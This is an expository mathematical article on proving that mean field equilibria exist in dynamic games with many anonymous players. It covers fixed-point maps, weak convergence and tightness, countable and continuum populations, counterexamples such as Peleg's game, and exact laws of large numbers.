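# Proving that a mean field equilibrium exists: countable and continuous state spaces, countable and continuum populations

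## What a mean field equilibrium is and what an existence proof must show

A mean field equilibrium is a solution concept for dynamic games with a very large number of anonymous players. Each player has a state, such as a firm's capacity, a household's savings or a person's health, and takes actions that change it over time. The other players affect her only through the distribution of their states, which no single player can shift. An equilibrium consists of a strategy and a distribution such that the strategy is optimal for a player who faces the distribution, and the distribution arises when everyone uses the strategy. Economists, engineers and mathematicians use the concept to study industries with many firms, saving, traffic, epidemics and crowds.

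The motive for using mean field equilibrium is partly computational. The standard concept for dynamic games with finitely many players is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a player's action may depend on the current state of every player. With 100 opponents and 10 possible states each, there are about 4.3 trillion possible distributions of opponents over states, even counting only how many opponents are in each state, and a strategy must specify an action for each distribution. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) also argues that as the number of players grows, it becomes hard to believe that anyone tracks all the others. In a mean field equilibrium, a player responds to her own state and takes the distribution of players over states as given.

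The definition is circular because the best strategy depends on the distribution, which depends on the strategy. An existence proof must show that at least one strategy is optimal given the distribution it produces.

### The game

Time runs in periods $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Up to the choice of letters, the ingredients are those of Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*:

- a state space $X$, which may be a finite set, the integers, a region of $\mathbb{R}^n$ or any other separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset);
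- an action set $A$, and for each state $x$ the set $\Gamma(x) \subseteq A$ of actions available there;
- the population distribution $\mu$, an element of the set $\mathcal{P}(X)$ of all probability distributions on $X$;
- a transition kernel $p(\cdot \mid x, a, \mu)$, the distribution of a player's next state when she is in state $x$, takes action $a$ and faces the population $\mu$;
- a one-period payoff $r(x, a, \mu)$;
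- a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so that a player maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \beta^t r(x_t, a_t, \mu_t)$.

Two assumptions are built into this list. One is anonymity. In a game with $m$ players, the payoff and the kernel of player $i$ depend on the others only through the fraction of them in each state,

$$\mu_{-i}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\{x_j = y\}.$$

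The other is that, given the past, the players' next states are independent of one another, so no aggregate shock hits everyone. This is why we treat $\mu$ as non-random when the population is infinite, though what "infinite" should mean is a separate question.

Light and Weintraub's example of capacity competition has both features. A firm in state $x$ can produce $\bar q(x)$ units and invests $a$ at unit cost $d$. Its profit is $P\left(\int \bar q(y)\,\mu(dy)\right)\bar q(x) - d\,a$, where $P$ is the market price as a function of total output. Its next state is $((1-\delta)x + k(a))\zeta$, where $\delta$ is the depreciation rate, $k$ is an increasing function and $\zeta$ is a random shock private to the firm. Rivals affect the firm only through their average capacity.

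### Stationary equilibrium and equilibrium along a path

Fix a population distribution $\mu$ and suppose that it never changes. A player then faces an ordinary one-person decision problem, whose value function $V$ solves the Bellman equation

$$V(x,\mu) = \max_{a \in \Gamma(x)} \left[ r(x,a,\mu) + \beta \int_X V(y,\mu)\, p(dy \mid x,a,\mu) \right].$$

A stationary equilibrium is a pair $(g, \mu)$ of a strategy $g: X \to A$ and a distribution $\mu$ such that

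- (optimality) $g(x)$ attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for every state $x$;
- (consistency) $\mu(B) = \int_X p(B \mid x, g(x), \mu)\, \mu(dx)$ for every measurable set $B \subseteq X$.

Consistency means that $\mu$ is an invariant distribution of the Markov chain a single player follows. If today's states have distribution $\mu$ and everyone uses $g$, tomorrow's states also have distribution $\mu$. On the right-hand side, $\mu$ appears both as the population the kernel depends on and as the distribution the kernel acts on. The equation is therefore not linear in $\mu$, and the textbook theory of invariant distributions doesn't solve it.

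Often the population does not start at a stationary distribution, and its distribution changes over time. *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) defines equilibrium for that case. Given an initial distribution $\mu_0$, an equilibrium is a sequence of strategies $(g_t)$ and a population path $(\mu_t)$ that satisfy two conditions. Optimality requires that $(g_t)$ maximise the expected discounted payoff of a player who starts from $\mu_0$ and faces $\mu_t$ at each date $t$. Consistency requires that $\mu_{t+1}(B) = \int_X p(B \mid x, g_t(x), \mu_t)\,\mu_t(dx)$ for every $t$ and $B$. A strategy therefore needs to be optimal only at states that players reach, up to a set of probability zero, whereas the stationary definition requires optimality at every $x$. The difference is usually harmless, because changing a strategy at states nobody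 visits does not affect the population path, but a proof should state which version it establishes.

A two-state epidemic game from Guo and Laurière (2026), *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, illustrates the definitions. A player is susceptible or infected, and $i$ denotes the infected share of the population. A susceptible player who socialises becomes infected with probability proportional to $i$, while one who distances does not become infected. Being infected costs 1 per period and distancing costs $c$. The illustrative values used here are an infection probability of $0.8i$, a recovery probability of 0.2, $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$.

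If everyone socialises, the infected share moves from $i$ to $0.8i + 0.8i(1-i) = 1.6i - 0.8i^2$, which leaves $i$ unchanged at $i = 0$ and at $i = 0.75$. Socialising is clearly optimal at $i = 0$. At $i = 0.75$, let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between being susceptible and being infected. It solves $\Delta = 1 + 0.9\,(1 - 0.6 - 0.2)\,\Delta$, so $\Delta \approx 1.22$. A susceptible player who socialises for one period has an expected loss of $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 1.22 \approx 0.66$, which is less than the 0.7 lost by distancing, so socialising is optimal here too. Both shares therefore belong to stationary equilibria with the same strategy. This is why *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) defines an equilibrium as a pair of a strategy and a stationary distribution. A strategy can have several stationary distributions, so it does not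 by itself determine which one the population is in.

Along a path there is no such ambiguity, because the starting point and the strategies determine everything after. If the same game starts with 10% infected and everyone socialises, the infected share rises to 15.2%, then 22.5%, and climbs towards 75%. The expected cost of socialising stays below 0.66 at every date, so this is an equilibrium along a path.

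Every stationary equilibrium is also an equilibrium along a path if the population starts at its stationary distribution. A population that starts elsewhere may never reach that distribution. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) gives a simple reason, which an example with two states illustrates. If every player switches state each period, whatever anyone does, the only stationary distribution has half the players in each state. But a population that starts with everyone in one state moves back and forth between the two forever. An existence theorem for stationary equilibria therefore doesn't show whether a given population ends up in one.

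### One map and its fixed points

Suppose for the moment that each state has a single best action against each $\mu$, and write it $g(x,\mu)$. Define a map $\Phi$ from $\mathcal{P}(X)$ to itself by

$$\Phi(\mu)(B) = \int_X p(B \mid x, g(x,\mu), \mu)\, \mu(dx).$$

The map $\Phi$ takes a distribution $\mu$ and returns the distribution one period later when every player responds optimally to $\mu$. If $\Phi(\mu) = \mu$, then $(g(\cdot,\mu), \mu)$ is a stationary equilibrium, because $g(\cdot,\mu)$ is optimal by construction and $\Phi(\mu)=\mu$ is the consistency condition. Conversely, if $(g(\cdot,\mu), \mu)$ is a stationary equilibrium, then $\Phi(\mu)=\mu$. To prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, we therefore only need to prove that $\Phi$ has a fixed point.

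Other maps have the same fixed points. Adlakha and colleagues send $\mu$ to the set of all *invariant* distributions of the chain that results when players respond optimally to $\mu$. This map requires an invariant distribution to exist for every conjectured $\mu$, including those far from equilibrium, while the one-period map of Light and Weintraub does not. Guo and Laurière, who work with paths of distributions, also use a map that takes a strategy to the path it generates and then to the best responses to that path. The choice of map matters because a fixed-point theorem may apply to one map and not to another.

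Now lower the cost of distancing in the epidemic game to $c = 0.3$. Susceptible players prefer to socialise when $i < 1/6$ and to keep their distance when $i > 1/6$. At exactly $1/6$ they are indifferent, and any fraction of them may do either. The infected share next period is then

- $1.6i - 0.8i^2$ if $i < 1/6$;
- $0.8i$ if $i > 1/6$;
- anything between 0.133 and 0.244 if $i = 1/6$.

This is now a correspondence, a map that assigns a set to each input, and a fixed point is a point that belongs to its own image. The share $i = 1/6$ is a fixed point, with 30% of the susceptible players socialising in each period.

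If all susceptible players had to take the same action without randomising, the image of $1/6$ would shrink to its two endpoints and this equilibrium would vanish, but the infection-free one, $i = 0$, would remain. If there is also a 1% risk per period of catching the disease from outside, whatever a player does, $i = 0$ is no longer an equilibrium either. The point of indifference moves to about 0.172, and the map lies above the diagonal up to that point and below it afterwards, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation. Jovanovic and Rosenthal solve this problem in general by working with joint distributions of states and actions.

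### Convergence, compactness and closed graphs

Fixed-point theorems need a notion of closeness between distributions. The usual one is weak convergence: $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$ if

$$\int_X f\,d\mu_n \to \int_X f\,d\mu \quad \text{for every bounded continuous } f: X \to \mathbb{R}.$$

If all players are at the point $1/n$, the distribution is the point mass $\delta_{1/n}$, which converges weakly to $\delta_0$. Total variation is a stricter notion that compares the probabilities of all sets directly, and under it $\delta_{1/n}$ and $\delta_0$ are as far apart as two distributions can be, for every $n$. When $X$ is separable, weak convergence comes from a metric, so arguments with sequences suffice. In particular, a set of distributions is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of the set.

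For a correspondence, the right form of continuity is a closed graph, which means that if $\mu_n \to \mu$, $\nu_n \in \Phi(\mu_n)$ and $\nu_n \to \nu$, then $\nu \in \Phi(\mu)$. The epidemic correspondence has a closed graph. Its images tend to 0.244 as $i$ rises to $1/6$ and to 0.133 as $i$ falls to $1/6$, and the image of $1/6$ contains both values. If that image left out either endpoint, the graph would not be closed.

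### The fixed-point theorems

| Theorem | Set | Map from the set into itself | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banach | nonempty complete metric space | function that shrinks all distances by a common factor below 1 | exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any start converges to it |
| Brouwer | nonempty, compact, convex, in $\mathbb{R}^n$ | continuous function | at least one fixed point |
| Schauder–Tychonoff | nonempty, compact, convex, in a locally convex Hausdorff space | continuous function | at least one fixed point |
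| Kakutani | as for Brouwer | correspondence with closed graph and nonempty convex values | at least one fixed point |
| Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg | as for Schauder–Tychonoff | correspondence with closed graph and nonempty convex values | at least one fixed point |

A locally convex space is a vector space with a topology in which every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods, and "Hausdorff" means that distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods. The finite signed measures on $X$ form such a space under weak convergence, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is a convex subset of it, since a mixture of two distributions is a distribution. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's theorem beyond Euclidean space and applied the result to Nash equilibrium in games with continuous payoffs. Some authors require an upper hemicontinuous correspondence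 with closed values instead of a closed graph, which is equivalent on a compact Hausdorff set.

These proofs use Banach's theorem to solve the Bellman equation. With bounded payoffs, the right-hand side of the equation is a contraction with factor $\beta$, so there is a unique value function for each $\mu$. Applying the theorem to the equilibrium itself is much harder. Guo and Laurière do so for finite state and action sets by assuming that the best response is unique and varies little enough with the population. But with finitely many actions, a unique best response is never randomised, so it takes values in a finite set, and a continuous map from a connected set into a finite set is constant. The assumption therefore holds only where the best strategy does not depend on the population, and their own example is a game with a dominant action. They also prove existence with Kakutani's theorem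 whenever payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous in the population, but that theorem provides neither uniqueness nor a way to compute the equilibrium.

### Why infinite state spaces are harder

With $K$ states, a population distribution is a list of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of such lists is closed and bounded in $\mathbb{R}^K$, hence compact, and proving that $\Phi$ is continuous means proving that finitely many finite sums are continuous. With infinitely many states, $\mathcal{P}(X)$ contains infinitely many point masses, none of them a linear combination of the others, so no finite-dimensional space can contain it. In an infinite-dimensional space, closed and bounded sets need not be compact.

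If $X$ is a compact metric space, such as the interval $[0,1]$, then $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is compact under weak convergence (though not in total variation). If $X = \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$, then $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is not compact, because the mass in the sequence $\delta_0, \delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ moves off to infinity and no subsequence converges. Suppose, for example, that every player moves up one state per period, whatever she does. The map $\Phi$ is continuous and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is convex, yet no stationary distribution exists. If the states are capped at any $K$, an equilibrium exists, with every player at $K$. Adlakha and colleagues warn that the same can happen when players choose whether to grow. An equilibrium may exist on every bounded state space but not on the unbounded one, since players may want to grow without limit.

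The remedy is tightness, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ a single compact subset of $X$ carries at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the mass of every distribution in the family. A bound on a moment is enough. For example, if states are nonnegative and the average state is at most 5 in every distribution, then at most 5% of the players can be at 100 or above in any of them. Saldi and colleagues get their compact set this way, by bounding the average, at each date, of a function that grows without bound on $X$. The main step is to show that $\Phi$ preserves the bound.

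The other difficulty is continuity. Weak convergence helps with compactness because it makes it easier for distributions to converge, but for the same reason it leaves fewer functions of $\mu$ continuous. For example, suppose players dislike crowds, and a player at $x$ receives $-\mu(\{x\})$, where $\mu(\{x\})$ is the share of players at exactly $x$. This payoff is continuous on a finite grid but not on the interval $[0,1]$. When everyone else stands at $1/n$, a player at 0 receives 0 for every $n$, but in the limit everyone stands at 0 and she receives $-1$. Replacing $\mu(\{x\})$ by $\int \varphi(x-y)\,\mu(dy)$, with $\varphi$ bounded and continuous, makes the payoff continuous.

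Even with well-behaved payoffs, the function being integrated in the formula for $\Phi(\mu_n)$ changes with $n$, because the best action and the kernel both depend on $\mu_n$. The definition of weak convergence covers only a fixed function. Light and Weintraub regard this as the main obstacle in their existence proof, and overcome it with a version of the bounded convergence theorem that allows the function and the measure to vary together.

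### Where the theory comes from

The economic line of work begins with games played once. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, borrowed the idea of a continuum of traders from mathematical economics and proved that, under a restriction on payoffs, a game with a continuum of players has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Mas-Colell's note *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) restated the result using distributions instead of functions that assign an action to each player. The definitions above also use distributions. Jovanovic and Rosenthal extended the idea to dynamic games in 1988, calling them "anonymous sequential games" and assuming compact state spaces. The term "stationary equilibrium" comes from Hopenhayn's 1992 model of an industry with many firms.

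The mathematical line of work began around 2006, when Huang, Malhamé and Caines, and independently Lasry and Lions, reduced continuous-time games with many identical players to a single player's control problem plus a consistency condition. Huang and colleagues called this idea the Nash certainty equivalence principle, and Lasry and Lions called it mean field games, after the physics of systems with many particles. In continuous time the two conditions become a pair of differential equations, one for the value function, which runs backward in time, and one for the distribution, which runs forward. The discrete-time literature draws on both lines. For example, Saldi and colleagues prove a theorem about mean field games using the method of Jovanovic and Rosenthal.

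### What a proof has to settle

1. Population: what set of players stands behind $\mu$, and why $\mu$ is not random although each player's state is.
2. Map: which $\Phi$, acting on which set. The proof must show that $\Phi$ sends the set into itself and that each fixed point yields a strategy which is optimal and consistent.
3. Topology: which notion of convergence. Weak convergence is the default, and unbounded payoffs may need convergence of some moment as well.
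4. Compactness: automatic under weak convergence if $X$ is compact. Otherwise the proof needs a bound that keeps mass from escaping, and the bound has to come from the payoffs and the kernel. Assuming it of the equilibrium would beg the question.
5. Continuity: of the value function, of the best actions and of the integral that defines $\Phi$, all with respect to the topology in item 3.
6. Convexity: of the set, and of every image $\Phi(\mu)$ where the best action is not unique.

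## Deciding what the population is: finite, countable or a continuum

Light and Weintraub remark that their existence proof holds whether the number of players is finite, countable or uncountable. No player appears in the proof, which involves only the pair $(g,\mu)$ and the map $\Phi$, so someone who wants only the pair doesn't need to decide what the population is.

To interpret the pair as the outcome of a game, we must again specify who the players are. Each player then has her own state, the distribution of states across all players must be $\mu$ with certainty, and a player's deviation must not change that distribution.

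Apart from trivial cases, a finite population never satisfies these conditions exactly. In the epidemic game with $c = 0.7$, the infected share 0.75 belongs to a stationary equilibrium. But if 100 players all socialise, there is a tiny positive probability in every period that all the infected recover and nobody else catches the disease. The infection therefore dies out with probability one, though this may take a very long time. For finitely many players the pair is an approximation, and how good it is remains a separate question. An infinite population can satisfy the conditions exactly, but only if we set it up carefully.

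### Countably many players

Number the players $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and let $x_j$ be the state of player $j$. The natural definition of the share of players in a set $B$ is the limiting frequency

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{j \le n : x_j \in B\}.$$

This limit may not exist. Put player 1 in state 0, players 2–3 in state 1, players 4–7 in state 0, players 8–15 in state 1, and so on in blocks that double in length. The share in state 1 is 2/3 among the first 3 players, 2/7 among the first 7 and 2/3 again among the first 15. The share keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

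When the limiting frequency exists, it can depend on how the players are numbered. If odd-numbered players are in state 0 and even-numbered players are in state 1, half of the population is in state 1. If we renumber the same players so that two from state 0 come before each one from state 1, the share in state 1 becomes one third, although no player has changed state. A payoff that depends on a limiting frequency is therefore only partly anonymous, because swapping finitely many players never changes it but rearranging infinitely many can.

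Limiting frequencies are also only finitely additive, since each single player has share zero but all of them together have share one. If player $j$ is in state $j$, every state has share zero, and no element of $\mathcal{P}(X)$ describes the population. If player $j$ is in state $1/j$, every state again has share zero, but the states converge to 0, and the average of any bounded continuous function over the first $n$ players converges to its value at 0. It is therefore better to define the population distribution as the weak limit of the distributions of the first $n$ players' states. Under this definition, the second population has distribution $\delta_0$ and the first has none.

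These difficulties disappear when the players' states are random and independent. Let $(g,\mu)$ be a stationary equilibrium, and draw the initial states of players $1, 2, 3, \dots$ independently from $\mu$.

1. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of a bounded continuous function $f$ over the first $n$ players converges to $\int f\,d\mu$ with probability one. Since $X$ is separable, countably many functions $f$ suffice to establish weak convergence, so the population distribution exists and equals $\mu$ with probability one.
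2. Everyone therefore faces $\mu$ at date 0 and moves independently according to $p(\cdot \mid x, g(x), \mu)$. The states at date 1 are again independent, with distribution $\Phi(\mu) = \mu$.
3. Repeat the argument at every date. Each date fails with probability zero, and there are countably many dates, so the population distribution equals $\mu$ at all dates with probability one.
4. One player's deviation changes an average over $n$ players by at most $2\sup|f|/n$, which vanishes. She faces $\mu$ whatever she does, and $g$ is optimal against $\mu$.

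So the pair $(g,\mu)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with countably many players. The numbering of the players doesn't matter, because independent draws from $\mu$ remain so under any renumbering fixed in advance. The argument requires the initial states to be random. If they are fixed instead, with player $j$ at $1/j$ for instance, the population at date 1 depends on what players do near 0, while $\Phi(\delta_0)$ depends on what they would do at 0. These two distributions agree only if $p(\cdot \mid x, g(x), \mu)$ is continuous in $x$.

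### Countable games without an equilibrium

A countable population can also destroy equilibrium. The standard example, from the late 1960s, is due to Bezalel Peleg, and Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, gives a short account of it. Player $i$ chooses $a_i \in \{0,1\}$ and receives

$$u_i(a) = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } \sum_j a_j < \infty, \\ -a_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

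Playing 1 gains 1 if only finitely many players do it and loses 1 if infinitely many do. Playing 0 always yields 0.

Suppose that an equilibrium exists, possibly with randomisation, and let $F$ be the event that only finitely many players play 1. The players randomise independently, and changing the actions of finitely many of them does not affect whether $F$ occurs, so $F$ is a tail event and has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. If $P(F) = 1$, the only best response is to play 1, so everyone plays 1 and $P(F) = 0$. If $P(F) = 0$, the only best response is to play 0, so everyone plays 0 and $P(F) = 1$. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no equilibrium.

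In a finite game, players could randomise to make the outcome uncertain enough to leave them indifferent. Here they would be indifferent if $P(F) = 1/2$, but infinitely many independent choices cannot give $F$ that probability.

Rachmilevitch also claims, mistakenly, that for small $\varepsilon$ the game has no $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, meaning a profile in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. If every player plays 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, then infinitely many do so with probability one, so each player expects $-\varepsilon$ and gains exactly $\varepsilon$ by switching to 0. Peleg's game is therefore also a counterexample to Rachmilevitch's main theorem, which states that a symmetric game in which changes by finitely many opponents never matter has an exact equilibrium if it has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The proof assumes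 that every action a player uses is nearly optimal, but an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium allows a bad action with small probability. The proof is valid if the definition of $\varepsilon$-equilibrium requires every action in use to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

A minority game from Voorneveld (2010) has no approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 1/2$, even under the weaker definition. Let $m$ be the upper limit of the share of players who play 1, which always exists. A player's payoff is 1 for playing 0 when $m > 1/2$ or for playing 1 when $m \le 1/2$, and 0 otherwise. By the zero-one law, $m > 1/2$ has probability 0 or 1. If it has probability 0, everyone must play 1 with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so by the strong law $m \ge 1-\varepsilon > 1/2$ almost surely, a contradiction. The other case fails in the same way.

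If the payoff $a_i(1/2 - m)$ replaces the jump, every player flipping a fair coin is an equilibrium, because $m = 1/2$ with probability one by the strong law and both actions then pay 0. The zero-one law still makes $m$ constant with probability one for any independent strategies, but best responses to $m = 1/2$ can now reproduce that value. In the minority game, no constant has this property. Peleg's game does not fit the mean field framework, because its payoff is not a function of the population distribution. The share playing 1 is zero both when nobody plays 1 and when only players 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on do, but the payoff from playing 1 differs.

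Peleg also proved that a game with any set of players has an equilibrium if the action sets are finite and payoffs are continuous in the product topology. Continuity in this sense means that the actions of some finite group of players nearly determine the payoff. The theorem does not help with mean field games, because a payoff that is continuous in this sense and unaffected by changes in finitely many opponents' actions cannot depend on the opponents at all. To see this, fix a player's own action and let $v(a)$ be her payoff when the others play $a$. Given two profiles $a$ and $b$, let $c^n$ agree with $b$ for the first $n$ opponents and with $a$ for the rest. Then $v(c^n) = v(a)$ for every $n$, and $c^n \to b$, so continuity gives $v(b) = v(a)$.

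### Repeated play and finitely additive strategies

Two general theorems do cover countably many players with discontinuous payoffs. Neither delivers a mean field equilibrium.

*Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) proves that a repeated game with countably many players and finite action sets has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$ if payoffs are bounded, measurable and unaffected by changes in finitely many periods. The repeated minority game shows how repetition can help. Players are numbered from 0, and a player wins the repeated game if she wins all but finitely many rounds. Suppose player $i$ plays 0 before round $i$ and 1 from then on. In every round only finitely many players play 1, so $m = 0$ and playing 1 wins. Player $i$ therefore wins every round from round $i$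 on, so every player wins the repeated game and the strategies form an exact equilibrium.

Long-run average payoffs satisfy the condition, but the discounted payoffs of the standard mean field model do not, because early periods affect them. The general construction also relies on punishment. Players follow a fixed sequence of actions and observe every individual's actions, so if one of them deviates, the others can switch to strategies that hold her payoff down. In a mean field game, players respond only to the population distribution, which a single deviation leaves unchanged, so the others could not detect the deviation and punish her.

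The other theorem is much more general. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, whatever the sets of players and actions, if mixed strategies need only be finitely additive. The finitely additive probabilities defined on all subsets of a set form a compact space, whatever the set. For finitely many players, the proof takes approximate equilibria of games with finitely many actions, enlarges the finite action sets so that every action is eventually included, and uses compactness to find a limit. Because these probabilities can integrate every bounded function, payoffs converge along with strategies, even when the payoff functions are discontinuous.

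With infinitely many players, an equilibrium as Khan and colleagues define it can violate the consistency condition of a mean field equilibrium. They require the players' choices to be independent only within finite groups. In the minority game, take the profile in which players 1 to $n$ play 0 and everyone after them plays 1, and let $n$ grow. In the limit each player plays 0 with certainty. But the share playing 1 is one in every profile along the way, and a finitely additive limit preserves that too, so the share is one with probability one. Everyone then wins by being in the minority, which makes the limit an equilibrium by their definition, even though the share playing 1 doesn't match the players' choices.

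Finitely additive distributions also let probability escape to infinity, which tightness prevents. In the example where every player moves up one state each period, no countably additive distribution on the integers is stationary, but a finitely additive one is, and it gives probability zero to every finite set of states. Capraro and Scarsini (2018), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, use distributions of this kind and point out a further problem: two finitely additive strategies do not determine a unique joint distribution. Suppose two players each choose an integer in this way and the larger one wins. If either player's choice is fixed, the other wins with probability one, so the expected payoff depends on the order of integration. Capraro and Scarsini average over the possible orders, while Khan and colleagues select equilibria that are limits of ordinary independent strategies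 on finite sets.

Khan and colleagues say that they do not yet fully understand how their theorem relates to models with a continuum of players. They do report that an ordinary countably additive equilibrium distribution exists if the distribution of players' characteristics is nearly tight, meaning that almost all of its mass lies arbitrarily close to a compact set. The finitely additive equilibria are then the ones that agree with it on continuous functions.

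### A continuum of players and independent shocks

Suppose the players are labelled by the points of $[0,1]$. The share of players in $B$ is then the length (Lebesgue measure) of the set $\{i : x_i \in B\}$. This share avoids the defects of the limiting frequency: it is countably additive, gives each single player share zero, and does not depend on an order of counting. Independent shocks, however, create a new difficulty. Economists had long assumed that if a continuum of players draw independently from a distribution, the realised draws have that same distribution. In 1985 Kenneth Judd asked whether any law of large numbers justifies this.

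Suppose that each player $i \in [0,1]$ flips a fair coin $x_i \in \{0,1\}$, independently of the others, and that $x_i(\omega)$ is jointly measurable in the player $i$ and the random outcome $\omega$. Then we may change the order of integration, and for every interval $[a,b]$

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\int_a^b x_i\,di\right) = \int_a^b\!\!\int_a^b \operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)\,di\,dj = 0,$$

because the covariance is nonzero only on the diagonal $i = j$, which has area zero. So with probability one, exactly half of the players in every interval with rational endpoints have $x_i = 1$. No measurable set can do this. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a measurable set of positive length fills almost all of any small enough interval around almost every one of its points. Independent coin flips are therefore never jointly measurable in this sense.

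Feldman and Gilles showed in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty* (1985) that the law of large numbers cannot hold at once for every group in certain countable families, such as the intervals with rational endpoints. Dropping joint measurability does not settle whether the law holds, because in the usual construction of independent draws the set of players with $x_i = 1$ need not have a length. Judd showed that one can extend the probability so that the law holds for the whole population, but also so that it never does.

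A dynamic game needs a law of large numbers that holds for subgroups as well as for the whole population, because the consistency condition concerns subgroups. Of the players in state $x$ today, a fraction $p(y \mid x, g(x), \mu)$ must be in state $y$ tomorrow, and earlier shocks determine which players are in state $x$.

Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, solved the problem by changing the spaces. Let $\lambda$ be the probability measure on the set $I$ of players and $P$ the one on random outcomes. A Fubini extension is a probability space on pairs $(i,\omega)$ that contains the usual product space, has additional measurable sets, and still allows integration in either order with the same result. If $x_i(\omega)$ is measurable in the extension, and for almost every player $i$ the state $x_i$ is independent of $x_j$ for almost every $j$, then with probability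 one

$$\lambda\{i : x_i(\omega) \in B\} = \int_I P(x_i \in B)\,\lambda(di) \quad \text{for every measurable } B.$$

The proof applies the same variance calculation to the indicator of $\{x_i \in B\}$ minus its mean, for countably many sets $B$ that determine the distribution. It also works for any fixed subgroup of positive measure. Sun also proves converses, which show that the law holds for all subgroups only if independence holds.

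The contradiction does not arise here because the player space is richer. Countably many intervals suffice to approximate every measurable set of players on the ordinary unit interval, but no countable family of sets does so on a player space that supports Sun's theorem. The law holds with probability one for each fixed group of players, but the exceptional outcomes differ from group to group, and there are too many groups to conclude that it holds for all of them at once. The group of players whose coin came up 1 always violates the law, but that group is not fixed in advance.

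With this theorem, the argument for countably many players carries over. The population distribution equals $\mu$ at date 0, the next states are independent with distribution $\Phi(\mu) = \mu$, and so on at every date. Players can keep their labels in $[0,1]$. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that this works if Lebesgue measure is suitably extended to more sets, though it fails on the Lebesgue interval itself. *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property* develops a weaker framework, in which the double integral equals the repeated integral in only one order.

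Nabil Al-Najjar's *Large games and the law of large numbers* (2008) avoids measurability problems by replacing the continuum of players with a countable set that is dense in an interval and has a finitely additive uniform distribution. Every subset of players then has a share, so any assignment of strategies to players is admissible, and Al-Najjar proves an exact law of large numbers. However, the distribution is not countably additive, so on an unbounded state space a proof must rule out populations like the one with player $j$ in state $j$.

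### Individual strategies or distributions

In Schmeidler's game with a continuum of players, a strategy profile is a measurable function $f$ that assigns a mixed action to each player in $[0,1]$, and $f$ is an equilibrium if almost every player's mixed action is a best response to $f$. The model contains no random draws. It defines the population's behaviour as the integral of the mixed actions, so the law of large numbers is part of the definition. Schmeidler obtained equilibria in pure strategies by restricting payoffs to depend on the other players only through this average.

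Mas-Colell dropped the assignment. Let each player have a payoff function $u$ from some set $U$, with a given distribution over $U$. An equilibrium is a probability distribution $\tau$ on pairs $(u,a)$ whose marginal on $U$ is the given one and which satisfies

$$\tau\big\{(u,a) : u(a,\tau_A) \ge u(b,\tau_A) \text{ for all } b \in A\big\} = 1,$$

where $\tau_A$ is the distribution of actions. Almost all of the mass is on pairs in which the action is optimal, and nothing specifies who takes which action.

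The two formulations can differ when there are infinitely many actions, because an equilibrium distribution may not correspond to any choice of individual pure strategies. Suppose that when actions are spread uniformly over $[-1,1]$, the best responses of player $i \in [0,1]$ are $i$ and $-i$. Splitting the mass at each $i$ equally between $i$ and $-i$ gives an equilibrium distribution. To turn it into individual pure strategies, the set of players who choose $i$ would have to fill exactly half of every interval $[0,b]$, and therefore half of every interval, which Lebesgue's density theorem rules out. As Khan and colleagues recount, Mas-Colell proved that pure equilibria exist with a finite action set, Khan and Sun extended the result to countably many actions, and Rath, Sun and Yamashige found counterexamples beyond that. Richer player spaces restore existence in more general cases.

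Mean field equilibrium is defined, following Mas-Colell, in terms of distributions. This is convenient for an existence proof, and a game with named players can be added afterwards. The law of large numbers then has to cover the shocks to players' states and, if the equilibrium strategy is randomised, their draws of actions too. Balder (1997), in *A unifying approach to existence of Nash equilibria*, derives results for countably many players, for equilibrium distributions and for continuum games from a single argument, so changing the formulation need not mean starting the proof again.

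### Players who differ

So far all players have had the same payoffs and transition kernel. Suppose instead that these depend on the player's permanent type $\theta$, which belongs to a finite set $\Theta$, and that a fraction $w_\theta$ of the players have type $\theta$. We can treat the type as part of the state, so that the population distribution $\nu$ is defined on $X \times \Theta$ and the kernel never changes $\theta$. Light and Weintraub show that their results extend to this case if their conditions hold for every type.

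A proof that takes this route needs one precaution. Since types never change, $\Phi$ may have fixed points with the wrong mix, for example a population consisting of a single type. The remedy is to restrict $\Phi$ to

$$C = \{\nu \in \mathcal{P}(X \times \Theta) : \nu(X \times \{\theta\}) = w_\theta \text{ for all } \theta\}.$$

The set $C$ is convex and closed under weak convergence, and $\Phi$ maps it into itself, so a fixed-point theorem that applies to $\mathcal{P}(X \times \Theta)$ also applies to $C$.

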